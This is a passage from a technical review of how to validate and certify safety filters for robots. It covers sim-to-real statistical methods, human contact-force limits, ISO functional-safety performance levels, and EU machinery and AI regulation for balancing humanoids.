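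Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss by multiplying every simulated result by a weight. When the simulator is a poor guide, the weight is close to zero. With the best weight, *n* pairs, *k* further simulated runs and a correlation ρ between paired results, the variance of the estimate is that of the real runs alone multiplied by

1 − (k / (k + n)) ρ²

With unlimited simulation this becomes 1 − ρ², so the simulator's accuracy limits the gain, however many runs it provides.

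| Correlation between real and simulated results | Real runs that 20 pairs can replace |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 105 |

Luo and colleagues found examples near both ends of this range. They measured how close a self-driving car came to another vehicle at intersections, using a simulator that reconstructed the same recorded scenes. The correlation between the simulated and real distances was 0.995. With 781 further simulated runs, 138 pairs gave an estimate as precise as 807 real runs would have. The correlation was only 0.07 for a four-legged robot's error in following velocity commands, and 400 further simulated runs reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6% because the pairs used to train the model could not also be used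 in the estimate.

Badithela and colleagues tested a Franka Panda arm that picked up objects, with 60 pairs per estimate. At correlations of about 0.7 and 0.6, their method saved over 25% and over 20% of the real runs. The variances they report suggest that it could save about 48% and 35% in a very large sample. The measured savings are smaller mostly because the method's interval has to remain valid for a small number of runs. They argue that the weighted method's intervals may not be valid with so few runs, since it estimates the variance from the same few pairs. In their tests, those intervals became less reliable as they added simulated runs.

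Their third test is the most relevant to safety filters. They left out the hardest of four starting positions, and the policy's average score on the real arm rose to 0.98 out of 1. The correlation fell to −0.05, and simulation no longer reduced the number of real runs needed. When almost every run succeeds, as a good filter is meant to ensure, there is little variation for the simulator to predict.

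Another approach is to add the measured gap to the simulator instead of correcting its average. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) drove a robot to a new random position before each measurement to make the measurements roughly independent. They then gave it a random command and compared its motion with a simple model's prediction. They took the largest error among *N* measurements as the bound on the gap. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 600 measurements give 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 99.5% of further measurements, and 100 measurements give the same confidence that it covers at least 97%.

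They then added random disturbances up to that bound to the simulator and chose controllers that avoided obstacles in at least 99% of simulated runs, again with 95% confidence. The controllers succeeded in all 40 further runs on small wheeled robots and all 10 on a four-legged robot. On their own, these hardware results are compatible with failure rates of up to 7% on the wheeled robots and 26% on the four-legged robot.

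The stronger figure of 99% depends on the disturbed simulator being realistic. The gap bound covers one step of the model, but a run can last 200 steps, so a bound that fails in 0.5% of steps could fail about once per run, and one that fails in 3% could fail six times. The simulator also draws new disturbances at each step, so they tend to cancel out, unlike the effect of a real wheel that always pulls to the left.

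### Rare, severe failures

The rule of three still applies when a team combines real and simulated runs. Suppose the robot sometimes breaks a safety limit in a way the simulator cannot reproduce, for example because a cable catches on a joint. Such failures appear only in the difference between real and simulated results, which the team measures with *n* pairs of runs. If none of the pairs contains such a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, and adding more simulated runs would not lower this bound.

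If neither the robot nor the simulator fails in 20 pairs of runs, all the differences are zero, and the usual formula gives the correction a standard error of zero. The result then looks extremely precise, even though a failure that affects 5% of real runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 pairs. The intervals of Badithela and colleagues are designed to remain valid in small samples, so they stay wide in this case.

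Failures also differ in severity, so an average can be excellent even if the worst run destroys the robot. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss safety-critical behaviour. They suggest extending it to measures of the worst outcomes, but those measures depend on the worst runs, for which real data are scarcest. Recording how close each run came to the limit helps, but predicting a rare violation from near misses requires an assumption about how quickly larger errors become less likely.

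Provoking a known type of failure can save much testing time. Suppose a humanoid lands hard on rough ground once per 100 hours, and its filter handles 60 deliberately provoked hard landings without a violation. By the rule of three, the filter fails in at most 5% of such landings, or about once per 2,000 hours. Showing the same through ordinary walking would take 6,000 hours without such a failure. The calculation requires that the estimated rate of hard landings be reliable and that the provoked landings be as severe as natural ones.

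It also covers only causes that someone has thought of. If a fault occurred at random on hardware as often as the wrong obstacle name did in Agarwal's simulations (six of 624 runs), a test of 16 runs would have an 86% chance of missing it.

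## Contact force and certified safety functions

The collision counts in these hardware tests weight every contact equally. A gripper that brushes a person's sleeve and one that traps a finger against the table each add one to the total, but only the second is likely to injure anyone. When a robot operates near people, testers also have to determine how hard it pressed, over what area, on which part of the body, and whether the person could move away.

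### What makes a contact harmful

Robot standards distinguish two kinds of contact, according to IBF Solutions, a company that sells safety-engineering software. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part so that it cannot escape. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to recoil.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Treat the body part as a mass *m*_h behind a spring of stiffness *k*, and the arm as a mass *m*_r moving at speed *v*. The peak force is

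F = v √(k μ), with μ = m_h m_r / (m_h + m_r)

Suppose the arm moves like a 5 kg mass at 0.25 m/s and hits a hand with a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. If the hand is free, the peak force is about 50 N. If the hand is against a table, it cannot recoil, so the reduced mass μ rises to the arm's full 5 kg and the peak force rises to about 153 N. The motors may then keep pressing on the hand. Padding that cuts the combined stiffness to a quarter would halve both peak forces.

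The area of contact matters too. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 5 N/cm² over 10 cm², but 200 N/cm² on a 0.25 cm² corner. According to IBF Solutions, pressure limits are especially important for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force is usually the limiting factor for broad or padded surfaces. Low force alone doesn't make a robot safe. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asks whether a weak robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife.

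### The published limits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out limits for 29 points on the body in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, which work in the same space as people. These are some of its force limits:

| Body region | Clamped | Free to recoil |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
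| Face | 65 N | None given |

The free hand in the example is well within its limit, but the trapped hand would exceed its limit if the arm kept pressing at 153 N.

The limits mark the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury. The evidence is stronger for the clamping limits than for the impact limits. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), describes a study with the University of Mainz that mapped pain thresholds by pressing a small plunger against the body. The 2016 document sets impact limits by multiplying the clamping limits by a scaling factor. A review by the research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019) found too few impact studies to set limits from the literature.

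ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The new edition incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, as The Robot Report explains, and its second part contains the contact limits. ISO (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new standard, and ANSI sells the two together in its *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package*. A new test should take its limits from the 2025 edition.

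A separate draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, would set limits for machines in general. For its mildest class of impact, it allows at most 0.18 J/cm², with a minimum contact area of 0.8 cm². At that minimum area, the limit is 0.144 J, the kinetic energy of a 5 kg mass moving at 0.24 m/s. The figures could change before publication.

### Measuring a contact on the robot

Testers measure contact force and pressure on a dummy surface instead of a person. The dummy typically has a spring to imitate the stiffness of the body part, a soft layer to imitate flesh, a force sensor underneath and a pressure-sensitive film on top. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to make and analyse these measurements. The draft's table of contents lists one group of tests for pinching and crushing and another for impacts.

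The tester first identifies where the robot could strike or trap someone, then puts the device there and runs the robot at the highest speed its safeguards allow. The force trace gives the initial peak and the force that remains if the arm keeps pressing. The film shows whether an edge concentrates the load.

The measuring device must match the stiffness and recoil of the body part it replaces. In the formula above, force grows with the square root of stiffness, so a device four times as stiff as the body part would read twice the true force. DGUV's table, based on force and deformation curves for 24 body locations, converts readings between devices of different stiffness. A device that is bolted down can't recoil as a free hand does, so it would read 153 N for an impact that exerts only 50 N on the hand. ISO's draft therefore covers devices with a moving part and includes a way to convert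 readings from fixed ones.

A working collision filter will keep the arm away from the device, so the tester can leave the device out of the obstacle map. The test then measures how hard the robot hits something its cameras missed. This measurement would suit the handover and feeding tasks of Römer and colleagues, which allow low-energy contact.

A good contact-force result at 0.25 m/s holds only while the arm stays at or below that speed. If only the research filter enforces that limit, the person's safety depends on the filter working every time.

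### What makes a protective function certified

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, classes a function like this speed limit as a safety function because it carries out a protective measure and its failure could increase the risk. To certify a safety function, an assessor needs a stated reliability, a known response to faults, and evidence that a fault in the guarded software cannot also disable the safety function.

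ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, expresses reliability as five performance levels. Each level limits how often, on average, a safety function may fail in a way that leaves people unprotected.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Average time between failures, more than |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
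| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

The times assume continuous operation. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d by default, and the 2025 revision states its functional-safety requirements more explicitly, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports.

Engineers calculate the level from the design, using the failure rates of the components, the share of dangerous faults that the system detects by itself, and the number of separate channels that can stop the machine. Suppose one controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If two such controllers can each stop the arm and constantly check each other, they would almost never fail at the same time unless the failures had a shared cause, such as a power surge or overheating. If 2% of failures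 disable both controllers, the pair fails dangerously once in five million hours, which is within level d.

Software faults do not occur at random as relay failures do, so a failure rate cannot describe them. ISO 13849 addresses them through a development process that includes written specifications, reviews, tests and controlled changes.

A QP running on an ordinary computer with a camera meets none of the three requirements, and successful trials do not make up for that. By the rule of three, supporting performance level d through trials alone would take three million hours (about 340 years) of operation without a dangerous failure, and the count would restart whenever the filter changed.

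A safety filter's response to faults is often unknown or unsafe. A frozen camera can keep sending the same image, and an operating system can delay the solver while the motors hold their last command. The Machinery Regulation requires a protective device to stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting when any of its components fails. Agarwal's filter instead passes the policy's command through when its QP has no solution.

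The filter on the H1 was also not independent of the policy. It used the same robot model as the policy's training and the same joint encoders as the policy, so one bad encoder could give both wrong joint readings.

A camera system can also fail when every component is working normally, as happened when Agarwal's vision-language model named the wrong obstacle. A second identical computer would probably have made the same mistake, so duplicating the hardware does not help. An optimisation could in principle run on a certified controller, with a solver that always finishes in time and a safe response when it finds no answer, but it is harder to show that the camera and its software will detect a hand.

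### Two views of the filter's role

On one view, safety depends on a certified stop beneath the research filter, and the filter improves performance by preventing many of the situations that would trigger a stop. If the filter fails, a laser scanner or speed monitor of the required performance level stops the arm. This arrangement lets a laboratory retrain its policy or replace its filter without certifying either, provided the stop remains adequate.

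This arrangement suits an arm bolted to a table, but it limits what the arm can do. If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the arm needs half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 m in that time. The arm must therefore stop while the person is more than 0.8 m away, so it cannot hand anyone a block. For a handover, the certified functions would have to limit speed and force instead, at values shown to be tolerable in contact tests.

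A filter can have a safety function even if its manufacturer labels it otherwise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, explains that software intended solely to optimise performance has no safety function. The provider determines the intended purpose. But the Machinery Regulation defines a safety function by whether it serves a protective measure. If the risk assessment shows an acceptable risk only with the filter switched on, the filter is part of the protection.

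The opposing view starts from robots that fall over when they lose power, which ISO describes as having actively controlled stability. The fall can be far more dangerous than the motion that triggered the stop. A G1 humanoid is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 35 kg with its battery. If it tipped over like a uniform rod, its head would hit the floor at about 6 m/s and the fall would release roughly 230 joules, compared with the 0.16 joules carried by the 5 kg arm in the earlier example.

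The safety case for such a robot, the documented argument that it is safe enough for its use, has to rely partly on the controller that keeps it upright. During a protective stop, the robot might have to take another step and lower its body before cutting the power. This is compatible with the first view if a simple certified controller takes over from the learned policy and sits the robot down. However, that controller needs working motors, sensors and battery power, and it may take over when the robot is already off balance. After a hard push, it may have to make the robot fall away from people, as the FAITH filter did with the boxes.

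The Machinery Regulation permits a stop that keeps the motors powered for operational reasons, if the control system monitors it. An emergency stop has to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. Machines do not need an emergency stop device if it would not lessen the risk. But a loss of power must not create a hazard, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall. A balancing robot cannot meet the last two requirements by control software alone, because the software stops running when power is lost.

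The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots that work close to people. If a fence or scanner keeps everyone beyond the distance a humanoid can reach as it falls, cutting its power may damage the robot but should not injure anyone, and the first view holds. For a humanoid that works beside someone, the second view is more convincing, because a certified power cut could injure that person. Such a robot needs a certified way to stay upright or sit down, which the hardware tests of research filters do not provide.

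### Where the rules stand

The revised ISO 10218 standard is in force but does not solve the balance problem. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their integration but not the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces.

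ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It will cover the robot itself, and a second part will cover the robot's integration into a workplace. ISO 25785-1 excludes household robots and remote-controlled robots. ISO lists it as a committee draft without a publication date. In February 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, gave a target of about May 2028. She called the schedule of 36 months from approval fast for a standard.

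The Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has recognised can presume that its machine meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European edition of ISO 10218-2, reproduced in the Slovak Office of Standards, Metrology and Testing's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), was prepared to support the old directive, so manufacturers cannot assume that it has the same legal effect under the new law.

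The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, as well as such systems when they are built into a machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms this requirement in its summary of the law. For built-in systems, the assessment applies only to the system that ensures the safety function. A learned walking policy would therefore probably not need it if separate software provided the protection, but a neural network that detects people so a robot arm can stop could need it.

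The regulation does not define "self-evolving" in its list of definitions. Many networks stop learning before they are installed on a robot. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that these networks still count as self-evolving because their behaviour emerged from training. This is one company's reading, and it has a commercial interest in certification. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission's guidance on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its editorial group in October 2026. The guidance will not be legally binding.

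The 2026 amendment moved most of the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them to the regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that until then, the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full, even though no recognised standards on AI under the regulation exist yet.

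Machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories are exempt from the regulation. A purpose-built test robot may qualify, but a commercial arm does not become exempt just because a laboratory buys it.
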